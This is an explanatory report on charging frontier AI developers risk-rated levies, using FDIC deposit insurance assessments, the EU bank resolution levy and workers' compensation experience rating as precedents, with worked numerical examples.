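# Risk-rated levies on AI developers, modelled on experience-rated insurance premiums

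## What is a risk-rated levy, and why charge AI developers one?

A risk-rated levy is a compulsory payment whose rate depends on an assessment of the payer's risk. Governments already charge banks and employers this way, and insurers do something similar with nuclear power plants. If a government charged frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) this way, a developer would pay less as its audited safety practices improved and more as they got worse. The aim is to make developers pay for some of the risk they create for other people.

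Every levy applies to some quantity, called the levy base. For an AI developer, this could be revenue, computing power or spending on development. A flat levy charges every payer the same rate, whatever its risk. A risk-rated levy varies the rate with risk, usually by multiplying a standard charge by a number called the risk multiplier. A developer with a standard charge of $20 million would owe $10 million with a multiplier of 0.5 and $30 million with a multiplier of 1.5.

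### Levies, premiums, fines and liability

A levy is a payment that the law compels and for which the payer gets nothing definite in return, whether it is called a tax, a fee or an assessment. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses the word "taxes" only for "compulsory unrequited payments" to government, where "unrequited" means that the benefits a taxpayer receives are not normally in proportion to what it pays.

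An insurance premium, in contrast, buys a promise that the insurer will pay certain losses. People take less care when someone else bears the loss, an effect economists call moral hazard. A levy comes with no promise to pay losses, although a developer might still count on the government to rescue it after a disaster.

A levy is charged on lawful conduct, whereas a fine punishes a breach of the rules. The OECD excludes fines from its definition of taxes. Faivre and Cen (2026) discuss AI taxes for many purposes besides safety in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that a tax puts a price on a harmful activity without forbidding it, so firms may continue as long as the activity remains profitable after tax. A levy is therefore a poor tool against conduct that would be unacceptable at any price.

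Under legal liability, a court orders an injurer to pay damages after someone suffers harm and sues. *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by the Harvard legal economist Shavell (2005), describes two basic rules. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident it causes. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the standard the court sets. Strict liability requires little of the state, because a court needs to measure only the harm that has happened. Whoever sets a risk-rated levy has to judge the danger beforehand, and the payer owes the money even if no accident occurs.

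### Rating by past losses and rating by practice

An insurer or a government can judge a payer's risk from that payer's past losses or claims, which is called experience rating. It can also inspect the payer's precautions and controls and base the charge on what it finds, which is called practice rating.

Experience rating works well for frequent, small accidents, because a few years of claims are enough to tell a careful firm from a careless one. It fails for rare disasters. If one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 100 chance, the safer firm has a 98% chance of a clean record after twenty years, and the other has an 82% chance. If both records are clean, they are almost no help in telling which firm is safer. The first loss that could distinguish the firms would be the catastrophe that the levy is meant to help prevent.

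So where disasters are rare, the assessor has to look at firms' practices. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how inspections of American nuclear power plants now help determine the premiums charged by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by the firms it insures). Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, also found that no AI accident on the scale of a nuclear disaster had happened by 2025, so there was no record of such losses on which to base developers' rates.

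Practice rating can reward only the precautions an inspector can observe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a nuclear utility. An insurer can easily check whether the utility has installed a safety device, and can reward it with a lower premium. It may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators, and in that case insurance weakens the utility's reason to train them. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004) likewise finds that compulsory cover dilutes the incentive to reduce risk if insurers cannot observe care. Much of what makes an AI developer safe or unsafe is probably hard to observe, like operator training.

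### Why a flat levy does not reward care

Economists who study accidents distinguish care, which is how cautiously someone does something, from activity, which is how much of it they do. A motorist chooses how fast to drive (care) and whether and how far to drive (activity). For an AI developer, care includes testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding them against theft, while activity is the number and size of the models it trains. A flat levy affects only activity, as a small calculation with invented figures shows.

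Two developers each spend $2 billion a year on training models. The careful one also spends $5 million on extra precautions, and its expected harm to others (the probability of harm multiplied by its size) is $10 million a year. The careless one skips the precautions, and its expected harm is $30 million a year. At first, the government charges each developer a flat 1% of training spending, or $20 million, which is the average of the two expected harms. It then switches to a risk-rated levy, which multiplies the careful developer's charge by 0.5 and the careless developer's by 1.5.

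| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Training spending | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected harm to others | $10 million | $30 million |
| Cost of extra precautions | $5 million | none |
| Flat levy | $20 million | $20 million |
| Flat levy plus precautions | $25 million | $20 million |
| Risk-rated levy | $10 million | $30 million |
| Risk-rated levy plus precautions | $15 million | $30 million |

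Under the flat levy, the careful developer is $5 million worse off than its rival because its precautions don't reduce its bill. The levy does discourage activity, since either firm's bill would double to $40 million if it doubled its training. But the careful firm pays twice the harm it causes, while the careless firm pays two-thirds of the harm it causes. The risk-rated levy raises the same $40 million in total, but the careless developer can cut its bill by $20 million if it spends $5 million on precautions.

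Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, proves the general version. A firm does *x* units of an activity, spends *e* on precautions for each unit and pays a tax of *t* per unit. It chooses *x* and *e* to maximise *b(x)* − (*t* + *e*)*x*, where *b(x)* is its benefit from the activity. Raising *e* does not lower *t*, so the firm's best choice is *e* = 0, and the tax influences only *x*. Society is best off when the firm picks the *e* that minimises *y(e)* + *e*, where *y(e)* is the expected harm per unit that remains after precautions. If the tax instead varied with precautions so that *t* always equalled *y(e)*, the firm's cost per unit would also be *y(e)* + *e*, and the firm would minimise its cost by choosing the level of precautions that is best for society.

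Real firms take precautions even without a tax to reward them, because they fear lawsuits and want to keep their customers. The proof concerns only the incentive the tax adds. Shavell leaves precautions out of the tax because the state may find them costly to verify, or because the firm may choose them after the state has set the tax. His example is an oil shipper, which can train its crews better or hire a pilot boat to accompany a tanker into port. A risk-rated levy on AI developers would have to overcome both obstacles.

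### Why liability alone may be too weak

One reason to charge AI developers a levy is that courts may be unable to make them pay for all the harm they cause, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes. In Shavell's 1986 paper, a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because its own loss stops at $100 million. It may also spend too little on the plant's safety. In Shavell's model, an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all under strict liability.

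An annual charge partly solves this problem. Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the firm can lose no more than its $10 billion in assets, so its expected liability is only $10 million a year. The firm could, however, pay an annual levy equal to the full $100 million. Shavell makes the same point about taxes in general, noting that a firm can often pay a tax equal to the expected harm even when it could not pay for the harm itself.

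The importance of insolvency to the present AI industry is debatable. Trout judged it extremely unlikely that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, because each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. It would plausibly bankrupt many start-ups, though Anthropic and OpenAI might raise new money if their investors did not panic. Contrary to his earlier work, Trout concluded that insolvency is not the main source of carelessness in the industry and that competition probably matters at least as much.

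Two things qualify that conclusion. The start-ups' finances can change quickly. By Trout's figures, OpenAI's annual revenue grew from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, which helps Trout's case. The $20 billion figure weakens it, because Trout chose that figure as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, not as an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. Damage of a trillion dollars would have exceeded the 2025 net assets of even the largest of these companies.

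Trout argues that competition leads AI developers to neglect the risk of rare catastrophes. Developers are racing for a market that they expect to be enormous, and a start-up that falls behind may lose its investors and close. Competition does push them to fix everyday faults, such as chatbots that invent facts, because a more reliable product wins customers. Work to prevent a rare catastrophe wins few customers and takes money and staff from the race. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports of hurried safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband a team that worked on controlling future systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. None of this measures how much care developers take or how much would be enough. Trout relies on intuition to argue that requiring developers to hold cash in reserve would not change their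 behaviour. He asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, and his gut answer is no.

Safety research also benefits rivals. A developer that finds a better way to control its models pays for all of the research, and competitors can then copy much of it for little. Each firm therefore has a reason to do less research than would be good for all of them together. A careless developer can also damage its competitors' reputations along with its own. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators were angry at the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects an AI disaster to have a similar effect.

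A risk-rated levy would not fix all of these problems. It would reward a developer for making its own models safer, but not for research that helped other firms, unless the rating gave credit for publishing that research or the government spent the proceeds on research that everyone could use. A discount of a few million dollars might also change little when developers are competing for so large a prize.

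### How large should the charge be?

The standard answer comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when a producer does not bear all the costs of what it does. A factory's smoke dirties its neighbours' air, but the owner pays nothing for the damage, so the price of the goods is too low and the factory makes too many of them. A Pigouvian tax is a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. An owner who pays it continues only if the activity is worth more than its full cost, including that harm.

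A levy for AI catastrophes is hard to set because nobody knows the size of the expected harm. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 implies a charge of $1 billion a year, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 implies $10 million. Trout reports little consensus among AI experts about how likely such catastrophes are, so a government has no agreed probability to use. Faivre and Cen explain that a tax set too low doesn't discourage the harmful activity enough, while one set too high holds back useful work.

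Governments have so far used corrective taxes mainly against pollution, and Shavell offers a reason in *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*. A state can seldom build everything that affects expected harm into a tax. This matters little for pollution, because a given quantity of a pollutant may do much the same damage whoever releases it. Liability also works less well there, because victims often cannot prove whose pollution harmed them. Oil spills and crane accidents depend heavily on the particular firm's precautions, so Shavell thinks liability is likely to do better in those cases. AI accidents look more like oil spills in this respect. That is a strong objection to a flat levy on developers, but a weaker one to a risk-rated levy, provided that auditors can see the precautions that matter.

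Liability and a levy can also work together. In Shavell's 2010 model, the best arrangement is full liability plus a tax equal to the expected harm for which victims would not bring successful claims. If victims would successfully claim for 60% of the harm, the tax should equal the other 40%. The model assumes that a firm can always pay what a court awards, so the levy would have to cover a larger share of the harm for developers that could go bankrupt.

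A government that cannot estimate the harm can still choose how much more one developer pays than another. In the example above, the careless developer will adopt the precautions if doing so cuts its levy by more than the $5 million they cost. The government can learn that cost from salaries and invoices, without a theory of how AI catastrophes happen. But the charge is then no longer tied to the harm. A big enough discount will persuade a developer to adopt a useless precaution as readily as a useful one, so the levy can reduce harm only as much as the precautions it rewards do.

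## How are banks charged for their risk, and did it make them safer?

Banks in the United States have paid a risk-rated levy since 1993. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays depositors up to a legal limit when a bank fails, and it charges banks for this protection. The charge, which the FDIC calls an assessment and bankers often call a premium, is a levy because the law compels banks to pay it and any payout goes to depositors, not to the bank.

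Deposit insurance creates moral hazard. Depositors who know they will get their money back have little reason to ask what a bank does with it, so a reckless bank can attract deposits almost as cheaply as a careful one. A risk-rated levy should counter this by charging reckless banks more.

### From one rate to nine

For almost sixty years every bank paid the same rate for deposit insurance, initially about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) describes how this ended. Bank failures in the 1980s drained the insurance fund, and the FDIC concluded in 1990 that the flat rate made safe banks subsidise risky ones. In 1991 Congress ordered the agency to charge each bank according to the risk it posed to the fund.

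From 1993 the FDIC sorted banks into nine categories based on their capital and their ratings from government examiners. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the FDIC lose anything. Examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals. In 1996 they added sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. The ratings are usually called CAMELS, after the initials of these components.

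The table gives the rates for 1993 to 1995 in basis points (hundredths of a percent, or cents per $100). It also gives the share of banks in each category that failed within five years, which the FDIC later calculated from data for 1985 to 2000.

| Capital | Examiners' rating 1 or 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 23 (0.77% failed) | 26 (2.67%) | 29 (6.78%) |
| Adequately capitalised | 26 (2.03%) | 29 (5.51%) | 30 (14.43%) |
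| Less than adequately capitalised | 29 (2.30%) | 30 (7.10%) | 31 (28.84%) |

Banks in the worst category failed about 37 times as often as banks in the best one but paid only about a third more. The FDIC kept the gap small partly because it needed a lot of money to refill the fund and most banks were in the best category, so it had to charge them heavily. It also feared that charging weak banks in line with their true risk would push them into failure. A government that charged AI developers would face the same problem if the developers with the worst safety practices were also short of cash.

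### The years in which most banks paid nothing

Congress had set the fund a target of 1.25% of insured deposits, and the fund for commercial banks reached it in 1995. The FDIC responded with a rule that year that made its rates more sensitive to risk, widening the range from 23–31 basis points to 4–31. But in 1996 Congress barred the agency from charging well-capitalised, highly rated banks anything while the fund was at its target. Until the end of 2006, about 95% of banks paid nothing.

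New banks benefited most. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks, holding $262 billion in deposits, had never paid for the insurance. A bank in the best category could also take more risk without paying more, as long as it stayed there. The levy was meant both to raise money and to reward care, but Congress stopped it from rewarding care once it had raised enough money.

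Congress lifted the ban in 2006. The FDIC's rule *Assessments* (2006) then merged the nine categories into four and set charges between 5 and 43 basis points. Charges within the best category ranged from 5 to 7, depending on examiners' ratings and on financial measures such as overdue loans. The financial crisis left the fund at minus $20.9 billion at the end of 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDIC's Deposit Insurance Assessments and Reserve Ratio*. The FDIC raised its rates and made banks pay three years of charges in advance, a total of $46 billion. Banks were therefore charged much more after their bad loans failed than while they were making them.

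### The change of levy base

Until 2011 the levy was based on a bank's deposits in the United States, so large banks could reduce their bill by borrowing from other sources, such as the money markets. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets held 80% of the industry's assets but paid 70% of the levy.

In 2010 Congress told the FDIC to charge premiums on a broader base, total assets minus tangible equity, which is roughly everything the bank owes. The agency made the change in *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing* (2011). For a bank with $100 billion of assets, $10 billion of equity and $50 billion of domestic deposits, the base would have risen from $50 billion to $90 billion. The FDIC lowered its rates to keep total revenue about the same, and the large banks' share of it rose to about 80%.

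### How a large bank's charge works today

A bank's yearly charge is its levy base multiplied by its rate. The FDIC sets the rate for large banks, currently those with $10 billion or more in assets, with a scorecard that it introduced in 2011. Garnett and colleagues give the weights:

- Examiners' ratings count for 30% of the bank's performance score.
- The bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets counts for 50%. The FDIC measures it from capital, earnings, the quality of loans and how far the bank has concentrated its lending in risky areas.
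- The bank's ability to withstand a loss of funding counts for 20%. The FDIC measures it from the share of stable deposits and the stock of assets that the bank could sell quickly.

The agency then multiplies the performance score by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which depends on how much the fund would lose if the bank failed. The result is the total score. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) turns the score into a rate with this formula:

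*rate = lowest rate + (1.4245 × (score ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385) × (highest rate − lowest rate)*

A score of 30 or below gives the lowest rate, and a score of 90 or above gives the highest. The FDIC (2022) raised its initial rates by 2 basis points from January 2023, which put the range for large banks at 5 to 32 basis points. Established small banks have the same range, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The FDIC may then lower the rate of a bank that has issued long-term unsecured debt, which absorbs losses before the fund does. It may raise the rate of a large bank that relies on deposits bought through brokers.

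An invented bank has a levy base of $100 billion, a loss factor of 1, and scores of 50 on assets and 40 on funding. Examiners have rated it 2 on everything. The rules convert an average rating of *C* into a score of 25 + (20 ÷ 3) × (*C*² − 1), so this bank gets 45 for its ratings. Its total score is 0.3 × 45 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 46.5. The other two columns show the results if examiners downgrade its management to 3, and if they downgrade every rating to 3. Management has a quarter of the weight in the average.

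| | All ratings 2 | Management 3, the rest 2 | All ratings 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.00 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Score for ratings | 45.0 | 52.1 | 78.3 |
| Total score | 46.5 | 48.6 | 56.5 |
| Rate (basis points) | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Yearly charge | $78 million | $84 million | $109 million |

A worse opinion of the bank's management costs it about $6 million a year, and a worse opinion of everything costs it about $31 million. Because the formula cubes the score, each extra point costs more when the bank's score is already bad. Ten more points raise the rate by 3.1 basis points for a bank scoring 46.5, and by 7.7 basis points for one scoring 76.5.

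### Why the FDIC uses confidential ratings

When the FDIC designed the first system, some banks wanted it to rely only on objective figures. The agency refused because examiners talk to a bank's staff and see its internal records, so they learn more about its risks than its published accounts show. But it did not want to rely on examiners alone. If a weak bank raised more capital, the agency wanted its bill to fall immediately, without waiting for an examiner to revise their judgment.

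Examiners' ratings are confidential, so the FDIC also restricts disclosure of the risk categories based partly on them. Secrecy makes it easier for banks to be frank with examiners and prevents a bad rating from starting a run, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a particular bank is paying the right amount. Ratings can also go out of date between inspections. In 2009 the FDIC added financial measures to its method for the best-rated large banks because examiners' ratings and credit ratings had often been slow to reflect such banks' decline.

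Under its *Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (2011), the FDIC may raise or lower a bank's total score by as much as 15 points if the scorecard misses something important. It used this power sparingly from mid-2011 to mid-2015. Its list of *Large and Highly Complex Bank Total Score Adjustments* shows no more than four increases and one reduction in force in any quarter of that period, and none reached 15 points. Banks can object. One asked the FDIC to withdraw a 5-point increase, arguing that its holdings of bundled company loans were safer than the agency's classification implied, but the FDIC reviewed the evidence and refused.

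### A proposed discount for passing a test

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut its deposit insurance rates, with comments due by the end of August. Its insurance fund had recovered to 1.43% of insured deposits, above the legal minimum of 1.35%, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026). Small banks would pay 2 basis points less and large banks 1 basis point less, and the threshold for a large bank would rise from $10 billion to $30 billion. The ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC proposes to adjust assessment methodologies, rate schedules* (2026) puts the total saving to banks at $4 billion a year.

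The proposal also includes a small element of practice rating. A large bank could earn a discount of half a basis point by showing that it could fill an online data room within 48 hours with the documents a buyer would need if the bank failed. It would get four weeks' notice of the test, receive no discount for a partial pass, and have to repeat the test every three years. Banks that gave the FDIC temporary access to their data systems would get another half a basis point off. For the bank in the example above, each discount would be worth $5 million a year.

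An inspector can easily verify this precaution by checking whether the bank fills the data room in time. The test would be voluntary, and it would partly replace compulsory tests that the FDIC proposes to abolish. A bank could skip it if it thought the work wasn't worth $5 million. Banks would also get four weeks' notice, so a pass would show what a bank can do with time to prepare, which it may not have in a sudden collapse.

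### Did the levy make banks safer?

The FDIC has good evidence that its ratings identify risky banks. From 2007 to 2012, 0.51% of the safest quarter of banks in its best category failed within five years, compared with 60.6% of banks in its worst category. But the riskiest quarter of the best category failed almost as often (4.57%) as banks in the next category down (4.82%), even though in 2007 and 2008 the first group paid at most 7 basis points and the second paid 10.

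The FDIC later rebuilt its method for small banks, using data from hundreds of bank failures. It tested the new method with an accuracy ratio, which is 1 if every bank that failed had a worse rating than every bank that survived, and 0 if the ratings were no better than chance. For predictions from the end of 2006, the old method scored 0.35 and the new one 0.70. The comparison favors the new method, because the FDIC had estimated it from data that included the same failures.

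The agency had much less evidence about large banks, since few had failed. It instead looked for the financial measures that would best have predicted its own experts' ranking of large banks at the end of 2009. So even in banking, with decades of records, the rating of the biggest firms depends on expert judgement about which are dangerous.

The clearest evidence that banks respond to the levy concerns the change of base in 2011. Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire (2013), in *The 2011 FDIC Assessment on Banks' Managed Liabilities*, a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, compared banks chartered in the United States with American branches of foreign banks, which did not face the new base. As Garnett and colleagues summarise the result, the American banks, especially the large ones, moved from volatile wholesale funding towards domestic deposits, while the foreign branches did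 not. The comparison is sensible, though American banks also faced many other new rules at the time. It shows that banks adjust their borrowing when the levy makes one kind of borrowing more expensive, but not that they lent more carefully or failed less often.

The effect of the risk rating itself is harder to isolate. The 1991 law that mandated the risk-rated levy also required supervisors to impose stricter measures on a bank as its capital fell, and the FDIC used the same capital thresholds for both. A bank that raised its capital past a threshold therefore both cut its levy and avoided stricter measures, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which of the two motivated it. Examiners also inspect poorly rated banks more often.

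The sums suggest that supervision mattered more than the levy. In 1993 a bank with $1 billion of deposits and an examiner rating of 1 or 2 saved $300,000 a year by moving from adequately capitalised to well capitalised. Supervisors could restrict its business and eventually close it. The levy may have added to that threat, but the evidence does not show that it reduced failures.

### How the banks that failed in 2023 had been rated

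Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. Both had grown quickly and held large deposits above the insurance limit.

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, which its vice chair Michael Barr published in April 2023. Examiners lowered SVB's management rating in 2022 but still judged its liquidity satisfactory. Signature had an overall rating of 2 until the weekend it failed, according to the FDIC's review.

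These warnings added very little to SVB's levy. If its other scores had been like those in the example above, the lower rating for management would have raised its rate by about half a basis point, or $11 million a year on a levy base of $200 billion, roughly the size of SVB's. SVB made a profit of about $1.5 billion in 2022.

The scorecard was also a poor measure of the risks that led to SVB's failure. SVB had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. For a bank of its type, the only direct measure of that risk was the examiners' market-risk rating, which makes up a tenth of the ratings average and so about 3% of the performance score. About 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, which gave those depositors a strong reason to run. Yet the Code of Federal Regulations counts uninsured money in ordinary accounts as "core" deposits, which are treated as stable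 and improve a bank's score. A separate liquidity measure assumes that 10% of uninsured deposits might leave. SVB's customers withdrew about $42 billion on 9 March, around a quarter of all its deposits, and asked for some $100 billion more the next day.

The FDIC built the scorecard after a crisis that began with bad loans, and the scorecard was much better at identifying bad loans than at identifying banks whose customers could all withdraw their money in a day. A rating for AI developers could fail in the same way, by rewarding precautions against the kind of accident that has already happened.

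### Who paid afterwards

The government protected all depositors at SVB and Signature, including those with more than the insured limit, because it feared the panic would spread. The law requires the FDIC to recover the cost of such a rescue from the banking industry through a special assessment. When the FDIC set the terms in November 2023, it estimated the cost at about $16.3 billion.

The FDIC charged each bank in proportion to the uninsured deposits it had reported for the end of 2022, leaving out the first $5 billion. In the FDIC's view, banks with many uninsured deposits had gained most from the rescue. It estimated that 147 banks in 115 banking groups would pay. Groups with less than $5 billion in assets were exempt. The rate was 3.36 basis points a quarter for seven quarters, and the FDIC cut the eighth and last payment to 2.97 to avoid collecting too much. A bank with $50 billion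 of uninsured deposits paid on $45 billion, or about $15 million a quarter and $119 million in all.

The levy was flat, and the FDIC announced it after the end of 2022, the date used to calculate each bank's bill, so no bank could lower its bill by becoming safer.

A bank could lower its charge by reporting fewer uninsured deposits, because the FDIC relied on each bank's own estimate. In July 2023 the agency warned that some banks had left out deposits that they had backed with collateral or that belonged to their own subsidiaries, which the instructions did not allow. It told them to correct their reports. Leaving out $10 billion would have saved a bank about $26 million over the eight quarters. Some of the errors may have been honest misreadings of a form that had mattered little before, but banks had a clear incentive to underreport.

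### The European Union's levy and its court cases

The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks in the euro area, charged a risk-rated levy from 2016 to 2023 to build up a rescue fund. To set a bank's levy, it took the bank's total liabilities, subtracted its capital and insured deposits, and multiplied the result by a factor of 0.8 to 1.5, depending on the bank's risk. Small banks paid a fixed sum instead.

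The board first decided how much to collect in a year, then divided the total among banks. Suppose two banks each have a base of €100 billion, their multipliers are 0.8 and 1.5, and the board wants €230 million. The safer bank pays €80 million and the riskier one €150 million. A bank's multiplier depended on how it compared with the others. For each measure of risk, the board ranked the banks, sorted them into groups and gave each group a score. Half the weight went to measures of the bank's own risk, such as its capital, and the rest to its funding, its importance to the financial system and other indicators.

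Unlike an American bank, which can put its own figures into a published formula, a European bank could not work out its bill under this design, because its multiplier depended on its competitors' figures, which were business secrets. Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German public bank, challenged its 2017 bill on this ground. In September 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the bill and held that the rules themselves were partly unlawful because the calculation was so opaque. The Court of Justice, the higher court, overturned that judgment in July 2021. It upheld the rules and accepted that the board could keep other banks' data secret, but it also annulled the bill because the board had explained it badly. The board should have disclosed the boundaries of each group in anonymous form, so that the bank could check that it was in the right one.

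That remedy works when thousands of banks pay the levy. But only a handful of companies train frontier AI models, so even anonymous boundaries might let a developer work out its rivals' results. A fixed formula like the American one would suit them better.

The European levy also stopped once the fund met its target, which it did at the end of 2023 with €78 billion. The board collected nothing in 2024, so a bank's risk multiplier had no effect on what it paid that year, as in the United States between 1996 and 2006.

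## Do employers charged by their claims record have fewer accidents?

Employers probably have slightly fewer accidents when their insurance costs depend on their claims record, but they also seem to hide or contest more of the remaining claims. Almost every American state requires employers to carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays medical bills and part of the lost wages for people hurt at work. Workers' compensation is a good test of experience rating because injuries are far more common than bank failures.

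### How insurers set the premium

In most states private insurers sell the cover, so employers pay a premium, not a levy. The insurer divides the employer's payroll by $100 and multiplies it by a class rate, which the state approves for each type of work. It then multiplies the result by the employer's experience modification factor, or "mod", which depends on past claims.

*ABCs of Experience Rating*, by the National Council on Compensation Insurance, which calculates mods for most states, gives the example of a roofing company that pays its roofers $200,000 a year and its clerks $70,000. The class rates are $63.17 per $100 of pay for roofers and $0.75 for clerks, so the premiums are $126,340 and $525, or $126,865 in total. If the company has a worse record than similar employers, giving it a mod of 1.25, the total rises to $158,581.

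The mod usually reflects three years of claims, ending a year before the new premium starts. NCCI compares them with the losses it would expect from an average employer with the same payroll in the same kinds of work. It also divides the cost of each claim in two. The first $18,000 (in most states in 2021) is the primary loss. The rest is the excess loss, up to a limit above which nothing counts. The formula is:

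*mod = (Ap + W × Ae + (1 − W) × Ee + B) ÷ (E + B)*

*Ap* and *Ae* are the employer's actual primary and excess losses, *Ee* is its expected excess losses, and *E* is its total expected losses. The weight *W*, between 0 and 1, determines how much the actual excess losses count. NCCI adds the ballast *B* to the top and bottom of the fraction to keep the mod close to 1. Both *W* and *B* are higher for larger employers.

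NCCI gives the example of an employer with expected losses of $176,190, made up of $56,172 of primary losses and $120,018 of excess losses. Its actual losses were $68,584 primary and $31,985 excess. With a weight of 0.14 and a ballast of $47,400, its mod is $223,677 / $223,590, or 1.00. The employer's claims cost 43% less than expected, yet it got no discount, because its primary losses were higher than expected and the formula gives little weight to its low excess losses.

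NCCI does this deliberately, reasoning that chance largely determines how bad an injury is, so the number of injuries predicts future costs better than their severity. An employer with ten $5,000 claims has $50,000 of primary losses, while an employer with one $50,000 claim has $18,000.

The next table applies the formula to invented figures for two employers. The large one is 100 times the size of the small one, and 40% of each employer's expected losses are primary.

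| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium before the mod | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Expected losses over three years | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Ballast | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Mod with no claims | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Mod with one $50,000 claim (small) or 100 such claims (large) | 1.28 | 1.82 |
| Effect of one extra $50,000 claim on the mod | +0.49 | +0.014 |
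| Extra premium over three years from that claim | $14,700 | $42,000 |

A single claim changes the small employer's mod much more than the large employer's. But over the three years in which the claim affects their mods, the large employer pays back 84% of the claim's cost and the small one pays back 29%. The large employer therefore has a stronger financial reason to prevent the injury.

### Why a small firm's record counts for little

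A small firm's claims record depends mostly on luck. Suppose a careful small firm averages one claim every five years and a careless one averages two. Over three years, the careful firm has a 55% chance of no claims and the careless firm has a 30% chance, so a clean record is only weak evidence that a firm is careful. If both firms were 100 times larger, they would average 60 and 120 claims over the same period. Chance would typically move those totals by only about 8 and 11, so the records would clearly show which firm was careless.

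Actuaries call the weight that a record deserves its credibility. NCCI's formula can be rearranged to show it:

*mod = 1 + Zp × (Ap − Ep) ÷ E + Ze × (Ae − Ee) ÷ E*

*Ep* is expected primary losses. The credibility of primary losses, *Zp*, is *E* ÷ (*E* + *B*), and the credibility of excess losses, *Ze*, is *W* × *Zp*. If both credibilities were zero, every employer would pay the class rate whatever its record. In the table above, the small employer's credibilities are 0.5 for primary losses and 0.025 for excess losses, and the large employer's are 0.91 and 0.36.

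Credibility depends on expected losses, not on the number of employees. Washington L&I, the state's labour department, explains that a firm with many workers in safe jobs still has low expected losses, so its good record earns it little. A good record on catastrophes would likewise earn an AI developer little, however large the developer was. NCCI has since planned new figures that would, all else equal, give larger employers' records more credibility and smaller employers' records less, according to a summary from SAIF, an Oregon insurer.

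### What happened to claims

In 1986 British Columbia's Workers' Compensation Board, the public agency that insures employers in the Canadian province, began to extend experience rating to all the employers it was required to cover. The board could raise or lower a firm's charge by up to a third, so a firm in an industry with a base rate of $3 per $100 of payroll would pay between $2 and $4. *Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs* (Campolieti, Hyatt and Thomason, 2006) followed 4,293 firms that had not been rated before, using records from 1983 to 1992.

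| Type of claim | Claims a year per 1,000 workers | Average cost | Change after rating began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care only | 60.5 | $83 | −8.3% |
| Short-term disability | 64.4 | $1,807 | −8.5% |
| Long-term disability | 1.3 | $30,071 | +33.3% |
| Death | 0.05 | not given | no clear change |
| All claims | 126 | $1,381 | −8.1% |

Total claims fell, but long-term claims, the most expensive kind, rose. At the average costs in the table, the extra long-term claims would have cost about $13,000 a year for every 1,000 workers, more than the roughly $10,000 saved on cheaper claims.

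The board's rules may explain why employers did not do more to prevent long-term disability. The board counted only costs paid within 30 months, and it awarded many long-term pensions later than that. An employer could keep a pension off its record by appealing to delay it. Nearly all the firms joined the scheme in 1986 or 1987, so the researchers had no lasting group of unrated firms to compare them with. They adjusted for wages, benefits and unemployment, but something else that changed in those years could have caused part of the fall.

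*Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) made a better comparison, between 14,757 Californian employers whose mod (the premium multiplier based on past claims) rose from below 1 to above 1 and 226,177 other rated employers in the state. It adjusted for size and industry. The first group's claims fell 3% more in the first year after the change and 8% more by the third. By then, claims for injuries that kept people off work had fallen 11% more.

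An employer whose mod rises has usually just had a bad year, and its claims would tend to fall afterwards even if its premium stayed the same. To account for this, the researchers measured the fall from the year after the bad one. They may still have exaggerated the effect, because their comparison group included employers whose mod had just dropped below 1. If a higher mod makes employers more careful, a lower one may make them less careful, which would widen the gap between the groups. The researchers also worked for the bureau that runs California's rating system, which has an interest in showing that the system works.

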